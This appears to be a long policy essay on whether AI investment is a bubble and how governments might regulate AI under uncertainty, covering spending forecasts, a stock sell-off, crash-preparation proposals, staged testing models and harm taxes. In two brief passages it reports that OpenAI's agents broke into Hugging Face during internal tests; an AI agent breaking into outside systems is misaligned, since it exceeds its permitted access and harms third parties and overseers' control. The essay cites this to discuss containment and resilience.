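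Many sceptics hold more than one of these views. Zitron doubts both the finances and the technology. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, doubt that chatbots solve the problems people bring to them, and also think the harms make a middle ground of "responsible" use untenable. Some of these views fit together poorly. A system that can't do much is unlikely to escape anyone's control, although people could still put an unreliable system in charge of something dangerous. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, complains that much of the political left treats AI as something to hate, mock and ignore at the same time.

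### What the spending figures assume

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to Bloomberg. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it is a poor guide to what the companies will spend on AI in the next few years. The companies would also have to honour every contract for their spending to reach that total.

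Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, forecasts that AI providers will spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 through 2030. Over the same period, it expects no more than $3.6 trillion in AI revenue that it can attribute to data centers. According to *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026), data center owners would need $8.5 trillion to cover their announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return.

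The end date matters more than the 12% return, because $3.6 trillion would not cover $7 trillion of spending even if investors wanted no return at all. A data center that opens in December 2030 adds its full cost to the spending but only a few weeks of sales to the revenue. Even looking beyond 2030, Gartner did not expect the owners to reach a 12% return before the end of 2032, and they can't wait indefinitely because AI chips lose their value quickly. But Gartner also assumes that companies keep spending at their current pace, and they would presumably cut back if sales disappointed them, so its estimate is better as a criticism of the present plans than as a forecast.

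Gartner still expects customers to pay for AI. According to *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026), it expects less than half of AI revenue to go to providers that own much infrastructure, because most AI companies rent their computers. Hong reports that total AI revenue will reach $4.4 trillion by 2030 and that at most 30% of revenue will count towards the infrastructure. Those numbers fit the $3.6 trillion only if $4.4 trillion is the revenue for 2030 alone and customers spend about $12 trillion over the whole period. If Gartner expects customers to spend that much, it evidently thinks AI is useful.

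The losses would also be uneven. Amazon and Microsoft can pay for data centers out of their other businesses, but "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI computers, cannot. Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030.

The developers' own revenue is harder to establish. OpenAI's $20 billion for 2025 is an annualised figure, meaning that revenue from a recent month or quarter was scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, this can be well above what it earned that year. Annualising also assumes that customers won't leave. Zitron estimated OpenAI's revenue from its payments to Microsoft, which he took to be 20% of its sales, and concluded that running the models cost OpenAI two or three times what it earned. His estimate excludes training costs, which would make the losses larger, but it would also understate revenue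 if some sales were exempt from the payments. It covers only the period to September 2025, so it may be out of date.

### What businesses have gained so far

British firms estimate that AI has raised their productivity by about 0.5% over three years (Bank of England, *Monetary Policy Report*, 2026). Heaton (2026), in *Half a per cent in three years*, likens this to a team that handled 200 jobs a month now handling 201. The figure comes from a survey, so it depends on managers being able to separate AI's effect from everything else that changed at their firms. For much of those three years the models were also much weaker, so the figure probably understates what the newest ones can do.

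The same firms expect AI to raise annual productivity growth by roughly 0.9 percentage points over the next three years, several times what they have seen so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They still predicted a total productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so many may not have known much about what it could do.

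Technology can be impressive without making an economy much more productive. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) expects weak growth because AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. Frey notes that American labour productivity grew at an annualised rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but by only 0.2% year on year after the San Francisco Federal Reserve removed the effect of running people and machines harder. In Heaton's example, a tool that saves 30 minutes of work but adds 20 minutes of checking saves only 10.

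The Bank of England attributes just under a fifth of British growth since the start of 2026 to new AI activity, mainly developing and installing AI rather than gains at the firms that adopt it. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, made a similar point in EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026) but warned that investors may be paying for gains that arrive late or never. A sharp cut in AI investment could therefore hurt people who own no AI shares and rarely use the technology.

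### The November sell-off

On Thursday, November 5, two days after the midterm elections, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.36% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.52%. Eight companies with close ties to AI made up more than a third of the S&P 500's value (Rebecca Patterson, *The Midterms Rattled AI Stocks*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), so an ordinary pension fund would have lost money too. MacCarthy and Klaus put the total loss that month at about $3 trillion. On Friday the S&P 500 opened 1% higher and the Nasdaq 2% higher, still about 3.4% and 3.6% below Wednesday's close. Barrett's *What's really behind Wall Street's post-election whiplash* (2026) links the partial recovery to a strong jobs report.

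Patterson mainly blames the elections. Voters had favoured limits on data centers almost everywhere they had the chance, and candidates who campaigned against data centers had won, so investors had reason to expect slower construction and stricter rules. President Trump also blamed the Democrats' victory. MacCarthy and Klaus call this a rewriting of history. They point out that AI shares were already falling in October, when Gartner published its estimate and the neocloud CoreWeave lost 17%. In their view, investors had mostly realised that AI revenue was unlikely to justify so much spending.

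The timing doesn't fit either explanation very well. Gartner's estimate had been public for three weeks by November 5. The election result was clear on Wednesday, when the market had one of its best days in more than a year. Patterson attributes that rise to relief that Trump had accepted the result and to hopes that a Democratic Congress would push to end the war with Iran. Those feelings could have masked worries about AI for a day. Both explanations may well be partly right. Investors who already doubted that data centers would pay for themselves had more reason to sell once delays and new rules looked likely. Patterson adds that some investors may have had to sell to repay loans, which can deepen a fall for a few days or weeks without revealing much about AI.

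Even if the elections caused the whole fall in share prices, that would not show that the voters were wrong. A rule that makes a data center pay for its own power lines reduces its owner's profit and its neighbours' bills. The fall in the owner's share price reflects the lost profit but not the neighbours' savings.

### Whether slower building would help the developers

MacCarthy and Klaus argue that opposition to data centers could benefit AI developers. They cite the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who thinks it "might save them from themselves". Suppose the industry can support 100 new data centers but companies plan to build 1,000. Local opposition might then prevent some of the 900 that would lose money. The effect could be large, since one estimate they cite puts 41% of planned capacity in states that back a pause. Others think even a failed investment may leave useful equipment behind, but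 whoever paid for it has still lost money.

They also think scarcity could weaken the race between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic spend enormous sums on training because each fears that the other will pull ahead. If computing power became scarce and expensive, neither could expect its rival to gain as much from the next training run, so both could afford to spend less on training and use more of their computers for inference, which means running finished models for paying customers. MacCarthy and Klaus consider existing models good enough for almost all normal business uses. As evidence, they cite a report that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest model, had levelled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools.

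This argument has several problems. Local bans stop data centers where people object to them, which may not be where the data centers would lose money. Inference needs data centers too, so a shortage would raise the cost of serving customers as well as training models. A limit on new construction would also favour companies that had already secured their computing power, such as Anthropic, and could give them the lasting advantage they are racing for. MacCarthy and Klaus admit that inference may not be a successful business either. Customers are moving to cheaper models, and Goldman Sachs has stopped employees who aren't engineers from using advanced AI tools.

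### What AI did in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The following month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP does not equal VNP. Whether the two are equal is a question about which calculations are fundamentally hard, and it had been open since the late 1970s. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers that was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proofs of the local smoothing conjecture and of VP ≠ VNP have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

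These results refute the claim that the technology does not work. Zitron's prediction that the models would stay roughly as they were in November 2025 was also wrong. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test whose environments people can solve, the best models scored below 1% in March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November on the standard setup. Bender is still right that "AI" is a vague term, since people use it for chatbots, chess programs and systems that predict the shapes of proteins. Bender and Muldowney call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines", but the way a machine produces a proof does not affect whether the proof is correct.

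Someone with a narrower technical doubt, such as whether a particular product can replace a particular team, may also still be right. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. In one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. A computer can check a proof in Lean, but it can't check in the same way whether a business plan is sensible or a legal brief will persuade a judge.

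More capable models do not necessarily make their developers more profitable. Anyone can read a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without paying the company whose model helped find it. Better models may well attract more customers, but rivals can produce similar ones, and customers may choose a cheaper model that is good enough. So even if Gartner's estimate is entirely correct, the proofs are no less impressive.

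### When policy depends on the boom

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expected people to confuse a fall in the market with a failure of the technology. His essay *Bubble Politics*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, argues that there can be a bubble "on top of a very real phenomenon", partly because investors have made bets that can't all succeed. If a few countries end up running AI for the whole world, for example, most of the data centers that other countries built for their own use will be poor investments. AI companies also rely on government support, so a loss of political enthusiasm could frighten investors and make a small correction much worse.

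Leicht does not think a crash would stop AI progress, because companies had already committed most of the money for the next few years. He worries more about AI policy. Many experts won politicians' attention by correctly predicting that AI would advance faster than most people expected. If a crash convinced politicians that AI had been overrated, they might ignore the same experts' warnings about catastrophic risks. Support for data centers and other help to the industry could also collapse, and politicians might turn to cruder populist measures.

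Events since the sell-off fit only part of this so far. The three main proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI were still pending in early December, so the fall in share prices had not ended lawmakers' interest. But the market had partly recovered by then, and mathematical results that month made it hard to argue that AI had been overrated, so a longer slump might have a different effect. The populist backlash that Leicht feared did occur, but it began before shares fell, so the crash can't have caused it.

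He recommends that experts who tied their arguments to the boom stay quiet after a crash until the conversation picks up again. That may be shrewd politics, but it is poor accountability, because people who influence public policy ought to explain their failed forecasts. His suggestion to separate AI policy from the commercial success of AI products is much more useful. For instance, a warning about loss of control should rest on tests and incidents, not on the developer's valuation.

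Some laws depend on the boom more directly because they set duties by company revenue. OpenAI would remain far above California's $500 million revenue threshold even after a severe crash, but a smaller company could fall below it and face lighter duties for the same model. The European Union avoids this problem because its threshold depends on training computation, which doesn't change when sales fall.

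### The missing quadrant

People who agree that AI will transform society can still disagree about what to do. Kapoor and colleagues sort views of AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and by how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change.

Many AI chief executives take AI's potential seriously but not the bottlenecks, and expect superintelligence to overcome any obstacle. Some of the industry's strongest critics agree, according to Kapoor and colleagues, which is why they focus on slowing the technology down. Other people recognise the bottlenecks but treat existing jobs and institutions as fixed, so they try to limit the use of AI. The "missing quadrant" is for people who take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously. They would ask, for example, how to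 make drug trials faster and more efficient, so that patients benefit sooner if AI discovers more drugs. Kapoor and colleagues are starting a research organisation to work on such questions, so they have an interest in finding the quadrant fairly empty, though they acknowledge that others already work there.

Two of the three, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had already set out much of this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They argued that people could keep control of AI without drastic intervention, and that governments should concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They still want more attention to resilience, but they now also plan to measure how close AI is to automating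 AI research.

Their approach works better for some dangers than for others. Slow adoption gives workers and schools time to adjust, but it gives much less protection against an accident inside a developer. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't depend on customers adopting anything. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that better security at Hugging Face might have stopped the agents, which is the kind of resilience they want. But resilience takes time to build, and a developer's internal systems may improve faster than everyone else's defences.

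### Profit and external cost

Doubts about profits can't settle how much harm AI does, because a company's profit leaves out both the harm to outsiders and any benefit that customers get beyond the price they pay. These two invented companies show how far profit and the overall effect on society can differ:

| Annual amounts, in billions of dollars | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the service to customers | 12 | 6 |
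| What customers pay | 4 | 6 |
| The company's costs | 5 | 3 |
| Harm to outsiders | 0.5 | 5 |
| Company's profit or loss | –1 | 3 |
| Overall gain or loss to society | 6.5 | –2 |

Company A loses money because competition has forced its price down, but its customers gain far more than its shareholders and neighbours lose. Company B looks successful to its investors, mainly because other people bear $5 billion of harm.

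Profit and harm can still affect each other. A developer that is short of money might cut its safety staff or abandon a data center, leaving other electricity customers to pay for its power lines. A profitable one can afford better safeguards, but also a larger and riskier training run. The accounts alone do not show which effect is larger. Expected profits, whether low or high, therefore do not establish whether AI's external costs are high or low.

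## The case for regulating under uncertainty

A government can have good reason to regulate AI before anyone knows whether the boom will pay off or how much harm AI will do. One argument is that a crash would hurt people who never chose to invest in AI, so government should limit the damage beforehand. Another is that some harm from the technology itself would be impossible to undo, so companies should test before they release. These arguments support different rules, since limits on lending to data centers wouldn't stop a model from helping a hacker, and safety tests wouldn't protect pensions from a crash.

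### Who would lose in a crash

The financial argument has four premises:

- Investors may well have paid too much for AI's future revenue.
- If they have, some of the losses will fall on pension savers, unrelated businesses and taxpayers.
- Government can reduce those losses more cheaply before a crash than after one.
- Its precautions would be worth their cost even if no crash came.

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) gives one of the fullest versions of the argument. Asad Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group on economic regulation. He cites J.P. Morgan analysts who think the industry needs $650 billion a year in revenue to justify $5 trillion of investment over five years. In 2025, OpenAI had $13 billion in revenue and Anthropic had $4 billion, though both were growing quickly. In *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix,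 2026), Ramzanali told Hendrix that a crash was plausible but not certain, and that he could be wrong about how fast businesses will adopt AI.

He describes two ways the boom could end. In the milder one, most of the damage stays inside the technology industry, as it did after the dot-com bubble burst in 2000. Silicon Valley still lost 200,000 jobs in that crash, and seven in ten 401(k) accounts, a common American workplace pension, lost at least a fifth of their value. In the worse one, lenders lose so much that they stop lending to healthy businesses, as happened in 2008.

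Which of these happens depends largely on debt. If a company spends its own cash on a data center that fails, its shareholders bear most of the loss. If it borrowed the money, its lenders lose too, and they may owe money to other people. Some of the new borrowing is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, and those funds get much of their money from pensions, life insurers and retirement accounts. Meta's $27 billion data center in Louisiana, for example, belongs to a separate company that borrowed from such a fund, so the debt does not appear on Meta's books. Ramzanali told Hendrix that he had followed the subject closely and still did not know how much data center debt is private credit.

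He also worries about circular investment. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the $10 billion on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and its investment. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) is subtitled "Different deals, same customer." A pension fund might own a bond, a private loan and shares that look unrelated but all depend on the same company paying its rent.

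People besides the industry's critics worry about AI debt and circular financing. *Meet Your Overlords* (Roach, 2026) reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr discussed both on November 16.

### Laws for before and after

Ramzanali makes eight proposals to Congress, but they would not all help at the same time:

| Proposal | When it would help most |
|---|---|
| Curb circular investment, opaque debt and subsidies | Before a crash |
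| Prosecute fraud | Afterwards, though the threat may deter some beforehand |
| Turn abandoned data centers into a public cloud computing service | Afterwards |
| Keep funding AI research for public purposes | Afterwards |
| Expand unemployment insurance, hire technology workers for public projects and limit workplace surveillance | Mostly afterwards |
| Separate AI models from the data centers that run them | Either |
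| Regulate the largest digital companies like utilities, through a new agency | Either |
| Ban surveillance-based business models, such as targeted advertising | Either, but it has little to do with a crash |

The separation of models from data centers copies the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which kept ordinary banking apart from investment banking so that depositors would not bear the risks of speculation.

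Most of the plan is for the aftermath of a crisis, so it supports drafting laws early more than passing them early. Ramzanali argues for drafting now because lawmakers in a panic have no time to think about larger reforms and tend to make poor rules. After the 2008 crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which set up a council to identify companies whose failure would endanger the wider financial system. The government still had to step in when Silicon Valley Bank, which was not on the council's list, failed in 2023. By contrast, Elizabeth Warren had proposed a consumer finance agency in an article before the crisis, and Congress created one afterward.

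Silicon Valley Bank is weaker evidence than he suggests. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which Dodd-Frank's stricter rules automatically applied to banks from $50 billion to $250 billion, and Silicon Valley Bank was below the new threshold. Haste in 2010 may have contributed less to the bank's failure than the later decision to loosen the law.

A plan prepared in advance can also be a bad fit for the crisis that arrives. Ramzanali sees a crash partly as an opportunity to reform the technology industry, and a frightened Congress might pass an advertising ban that does nothing about bad loans. Lawmakers could set emergency measures to expire, so that they would have to justify renewing each one after the panic had passed.

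The best reason to act before a crash may be to discourage lenders from counting on a rescue. Ramzanali opposes a bailout and thinks that any relief should bring the public something in return, such as shares. Governments rescue banks partly because depositors would otherwise rush to withdraw their money, but OpenAI has no depositors. He worries more about disguised help, such as loan guarantees, tax breaks and overpriced government contracts. A government can easily rule out loan guarantees today, but lenders may not believe it, because a government that saw insurers failing would probably break its promise. Limits on how much an insurer or pension fund can lend to one industry would be more convincing, since they reduce the need for a rescue.

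### Scherer's complaint about the critics

Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, argues in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that lawmakers are preparing for the wrong crisis. He calls them "critics, not skeptics" because they object to higher electricity bills or harm to children but accept the industry's claim that AI is about to transform the world. His main example is a report from Senator Bernie Sanders, which warned that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years. The key source for that number was ChatGPT, which Sanders's staff had asked to read federal job descriptions and estimate which occupations were most vulnerable.

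It is a good example, but Scherer also makes claims about the technology that are now out of date. He argues that language models produce plausible text without regard to truth, that AI agents often amplify their errors, and that fears of mass job losses are therefore as speculative as fears of extinction. AI systems have since solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), published in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, argues instead that the dangers are real even though the industry exaggerates.

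Scherer's financial argument doesn't depend on the technical one. Many data centers rely on loans that fall due within a few years, so even if AI transforms the economy, it could cause a crash by doing so more slowly than lenders expected. For example, a data center might take ten years to earn back its costs but have a loan due in four. If nobody will refinance the loan in the fourth year, the owner defaults on a project that would have made a profit.

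### Whether the public loses either way

The law professor Aziz Huq argues in Jacobin that the public loses whether the AI boom succeeds or fails. He says AI companies have borrowed so much that they must sell their products on an enormous scale, most likely as a cheap substitute for office workers. If that works, income moves from workers to shareholders. Most democracies tax capital more lightly than wages, so governments would have less money just when more people needed help. If it fails, the companies will almost certainly demand a rescue like the one in 2008–9, and taxpayers will take over the risk.

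Huq's figure for the debt is wrong. He writes that the companies had accrued more than "$500 million" by August, but he links to a Forbes article whose URL describes a half-trillion-dollar gamble. Meta's Louisiana data center alone cost 54 times the amount he gives. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI boom's hidden $500B debt*, also puts the debt at $500 billion. According to Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*, debt issued for the data center buildout passed $680 billion by October, and the Federal Reserve counts another $3 trillion or more in leases and guarantees that the companies' balance sheets do not show as debt. The correction strengthens Huq's argument, because a $500 million loss would hardly affect the financial system.

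The tax argument is sound but incomplete. If AI moved $1 trillion a year from wages taxed at 30% to profits taxed at 20%, the government would lose $100 billion a year. But it would recover that money if AI also created $500 billion a year in new profits, or if Congress taxed profits more heavily. Huq also leaves out intermediate outcomes, such as AI becoming cheap and useful while most workers keep their jobs and investors take losses they can afford.

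He also objects that the United States may invest $10.3 trillion in AI from 2025 to 2032, money it could have spent on other needs. Much of that money is private, and if investors had not put it into data centers, they would probably have bought other assets rather than paid for public services.

Both losses Huq predicts depend heavily on what governments do, so his argument works better as a warning than as a forecast. His argument and Ramzanali's together make a good case for disclosing AI debt and limiting how much of it pension funds can hold. Those measures would cost little if the boom turned out to be sound.

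### When testing is worth the delay

The argument from uncertain harm is a form of the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may act against a serious or irreversible danger before scientists are certain of it. Governments endorsed an environmental version in the 1992 Rio Declaration. The law professor Cass Sunstein objects that a strict version would forbid everything, including the precaution itself, because delay also harms people. For example, patients may die waiting for a drug that AI could have helped discover.

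A more careful version of the argument rests on four assumptions: some harms cannot be undone, testing can reveal some of them in advance, the losses from delay are smaller than the harm it prevents, and developers will not wait long enough on their own.

Suppose a new model has a 90% chance of bringing $10 billion in benefits and a 10% chance of bringing none and doing $150 billion of permanent damage. The expected benefit is $9 billion and the expected damage is $15 billion, so releasing it now would be worse than never releasing it. If a $1 billion test could show which kind of model it was, testing first would be worth $8 billion. But if the company could withdraw a bad model after only $5 billion of damage, releasing it immediately would be worth $8.5 billion, and the test would cost more than the expected damage it prevented.

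### A model of approval and testing

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) makes a similar argument mathematically. In a simplified version of its model, one developer can sell an AI system to N households. Each user gets a benefit, u, which is the most the developer can charge. Each user also does some harm, h, to every household in the population, for example by worsening fraud or political polarisation. Society gains only if u is greater than N × h, but a developer that bears none of the harm will release the system even when u is less than N × h.

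Guerreiro and colleagues assume that nobody knows at the start how much harm the technology will cause, that the developer expects less harm than society does, and that the regulator can't see the developer's estimate.

Making the developer pay for harm after it occurs would solve the problem if the developer and society expected the same amount of harm. Suppose each user gains $100 from the system, and society expects each user to do $120 of harm to other people. Society would rather keep the system off the market. But the developer expects only $12 of harm per user, so it expects to keep $88 per user after paying for all the damage, and it releases the system. Unlike a judgment-proof company, the developer may have enough money to pay for the harm and fully intend to do so. Liability still fails to deter it because it expects to owe much less than society expects the harm to be.

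Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule with two stages instead:

1. The regulator compares the benefit with the harm it expects. If the benefit is larger, it allows a full release. If not, it allows a test on a limited number of users. A bigger test is more likely to produce useful information but exposes more people to harm, so the regulator chooses a size that balances the two.
2. The regulator looks at the results, then either approves the system for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it.

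The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer privately believes, because an optimistic developer will use its whole allowance. In the model, some developers also test voluntarily, but on more people than would be best for society. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that many people found voluntary testing implausible when they first presented the paper. In April 2026, however, Anthropic limited the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks. Financial regulators already use a similar method, the regulatory sandbox, in which companies try new products on a few customers under supervision. Britain introduced one in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed.

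The case for intervention is stronger if users don't notice harm to themselves, such as losing a skill because they rely on a chatbot. They will then pay the full $100 for something worth less to them, so the developer has one less reason to hold back.

### What the regulator has to know

The result depends heavily on whose estimate of the harm is right. Guerreiro and colleagues measure social welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's estimate of $12 was right, keeping the system off the market costs society $88 per user, yet by their measure the regulator still made the best decision. They also assume that the two sides disagree honestly and that neither has better information. Frontier developers usually know more about their own systems, and Guerreiro and colleagues accept that payment after the fact works well when developers are much better informed, disagree little with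 regulators and can be made to pay.

Testing narrows the gap by giving both sides new evidence, but only if the regulator can design a good test and understand the results. Guerreiro and colleagues warned in the 2025 version of their paper that doing this worldwide would require large public investment in computing power and expertise.

Guerreiro and colleagues have also changed their recommendation. An earlier version of their paper found that neither approval nor testing was enough, and that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the ideal when tests were cheap. A government would probably do better to use both testing and liability than to rely on the latest version of one paper's model. Testing can catch some harms before release, and liability gives the developer a reason to look for the ones that testing missed.

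Small tests are especially likely to miss rare disasters. If 10,000 people use a system without an accident, a statistician can be fairly confident that the accident rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But a rate that high would mean 30,000 accidents among 100 million users. Guerreiro and colleagues account for this in their model by varying the number of users needed for a conclusive test. At the extreme, only a release to the whole population is sure to reveal the danger, which defeats the purpose of a limited test. Red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make a system fail, can find some rare dangers much sooner, but the model omits it for simplicity.

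The two-stage rule also assumes that the developer can undo a limited release. If the developer can't, the regulator cannot use what it learns from the release, and Guerreiro and colleagues would have the regulator approve systems with more expected benefit than harm and forbid the rest. This matters for AI because a test can do damage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, before any release. The case for testing is therefore strongest when the test is well contained and a wider release would be hard to reverse.

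### Regulatory capture

A regulator that relies on developers for expertise may end up serving them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own advantage, a problem now known as regulatory capture. Guerreiro and colleagues called regulatory capture a significant risk in the 2025 version of their paper.

Mandatory testing gives large developers an advantage. If a test costs $50 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.25% of it on the test, while a start-up with $100 million spends half. The large developer might sincerely want strict tests and still be pleased to lose its competitors. Governments could reduce the risk that rules come to serve large developers by exempting less capable systems, paying for small companies' tests, and stopping officials from moving straight into jobs at the developers they tested.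 These safeguards would not remove the risk, but industry can also use its influence to prevent or weaken rules, so the risk doesn't show that having no rules would be better.

### How fast to adopt

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) asks how quickly an economy should adopt a risky technology, rather than whether a regulator should approve one product. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the technology speeds up growth in many sectors but might cause a disaster, that some sectors could not easily give it up afterwards, and that society learns about the danger over time. Under these assumptions, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, usually starting slowly and speeding up as people become more confident that it is safe.

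Their most surprising result is that faster improvement can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. This happens when the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A technology that improves by 10% a year is about 2.6 times as productive after ten years, while one that improves by 30% a year is nearly 14 times as productive. The benefits grow too, but an early mistake becomes much more harmful if a sector can't stop using the technology and the harm from a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits.

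In this model, companies adopt the technology too quickly when they ignore some of the damage to other people. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that in 2023 Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favoured remedying this with a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. For instance, a government might let AI translate novels years before letting it run a power grid.

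The assumption about learning is the most open to dispute. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger as time passes, however little it uses the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, they learn very little by waiting. Guerreiro and colleagues cite research in which faster adoption is better in that case, as long as people can still reverse it. AI probably involves both kinds of learning. A laboratory can test whether a model helps hackers, but it can't easily discover how millions of people will come to depend on a chatbot for company.

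Early electrical systems caused fires and electrocutions, and the industry's efforts to regulate itself were not enough, so governments introduced wiring codes, equipment certification and licensing for electricians. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that electricity spread slowly enough for people to improve these rules over time, whereas AI is spreading faster than governments can write rules for it.

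## The case for taxing or charging for harms

When a regulator approves or rejects an AI system, it decides whether the system is worth the risk. A tax on harm leaves that decision to the company but makes the company pay for the harm. Suppose a data center does $10 million of damage a year to its neighbours. If its owner had to pay that amount, the project would go ahead only if the owner still expected a profit. The government wouldn't first have to decide whether the AI boom is a bubble. Investors who had misjudged the boom would lose their own money, but they would have paid for the damage in the meantime.

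### Pigou's tax

The English economist Arthur Pigou set out the reasoning in 1920. He saw that companies ignore costs that prices leave out, such as factory smoke, and argued that a tax could sometimes correct this (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*). A Pigouvian tax equals the cost that one more unit of the activity imposes on others.

Suppose a company runs q units of computing. One more unit brings a benefit of 100 – q dollars, which falls as the company moves on to less valuable work. Each unit costs the company $20 and does $30 of harm to other people.

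1. Without a tax, the company expands until the benefit of another unit equals its own cost. That happens when 100 – q = 20, so q = 80.
2. The full cost of a unit to society is $50. The best amount is therefore where 100 – q = 50, so q = 50.
3. A $30 tax raises the company's own cost to $50 a unit, so it chooses 50 units.

The tax prevents 30 units that would have cost society more than they were worth. The loss per unit rises from zero at the 50th unit to $30 at the 80th, averaging $15, so the tax avoids a total loss of $450. The remaining 50 units still do $1,500 of harm, and the company pays $1,500 in tax. The people the company harms receive that money only if the law gives it to them.

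The government doesn't have to get the tax exactly right. A $10 tax would leave the company at 70 units and a $50 tax would bring it down to 30, and either would cut the loss from $450 to $200. In this example, any tax below $60 is better than none.

### Coase's bargain

Ronald Coase, an economist at the University of Virginia, pointed out in 1960 that the people involved can sometimes solve the problem without a tax. Suppose all the harm falls on one neighbour. If she has a legal right to stop the computing, the company can pay her $30 a unit for permission, and it will want 50 units. If the company has the right to continue, she will pay up to $30 for each unit it gives up. The company earns less than $30 on every unit after the 50th, so they can again agree on 50. The law determines who pays whom, but the amount of computing is the same as long as bargaining costs little and she can afford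 to pay.

Some disputes over AI are close to this. News Corp and other large publishers have sold OpenAI the right to use their articles, and a town can negotiate with the owner of one data center. But the authors in Anthropic's copyright settlement could not realistically have negotiated one by one.

Bargaining is even less practical for air pollution or fraud, because millions of people may each lose too little to spend a day negotiating, and each has a reason to leave it to the others (Olson's free-rider problem). People not yet born can't negotiate at all. Coase knew that bargaining was often too expensive, and he wanted governments to compare the realistic alternatives, including leaving a harm alone if the remedy would cost more than it saved.

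### When a limit is safer than a price

A government could limit the activity instead of taxing it. With full information, it could get the same result either way. In the example, a limit of 50 units has the same effect as a $30 tax. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that the choice matters when the government is unsure how much a restriction will cost the companies.

His rule compares how quickly the company's benefit from another unit falls as it does more (c) with how quickly the harm from another unit rises (b). If the government's uncertainty about the benefit has variance σ², the expected advantage of a tax over a limit is σ²(c – b)/2c², so the tax is better if c is larger than b. If b is larger, the limit is better because, as Guerreiro and colleagues explain, a small mistake in the price can cause a large and harmful change in quantity.

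Suppose AI proves more useful than the government expected, and the benefit of another unit is 120 – q. If each unit still does $30 of harm, the best amount is now 70. A company that pays a $30 tax will choose 70 without anyone having to revise the tax. A limit of 50 would block 20 worthwhile units, at a cost of $200.

Carbon emissions resemble this example. Warming depends on what the whole world has emitted over many decades, so one year's emissions from data centers barely change the damage done by the next ton. But the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply once a company has used up the cheap methods. Economists who apply Weitzman's rule to carbon therefore often prefer a price to a limit. Climate tipping points strengthen the case for limiting the world's total emissions over decades, but they don't much affect the choice for one industry in one year.

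A possible AI catastrophe is different because the harm might jump at some threshold. Suppose each unit of activity does $50 of harm up to 60 units, but going past 60 sets off a disaster that costs $10,000. A regulator who expects the company to gain 100 – q dollars from its qth unit sets a $50 tax and expects it to stop at 50 units. If the gain turns out to be 120 – q dollars, the company runs 70 units and causes the disaster. A limit of 50 units would have prevented the disaster, and blocking the ten additional safe units would have cost only $150 in net benefits.

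Nobody knows where the threshold is, or whether computing power is the right measure. Any limit would be partly a guess, so it would need a safety margin and regular revision. A tax would be at least as hard to set, and a company with enough investors could simply pay it.

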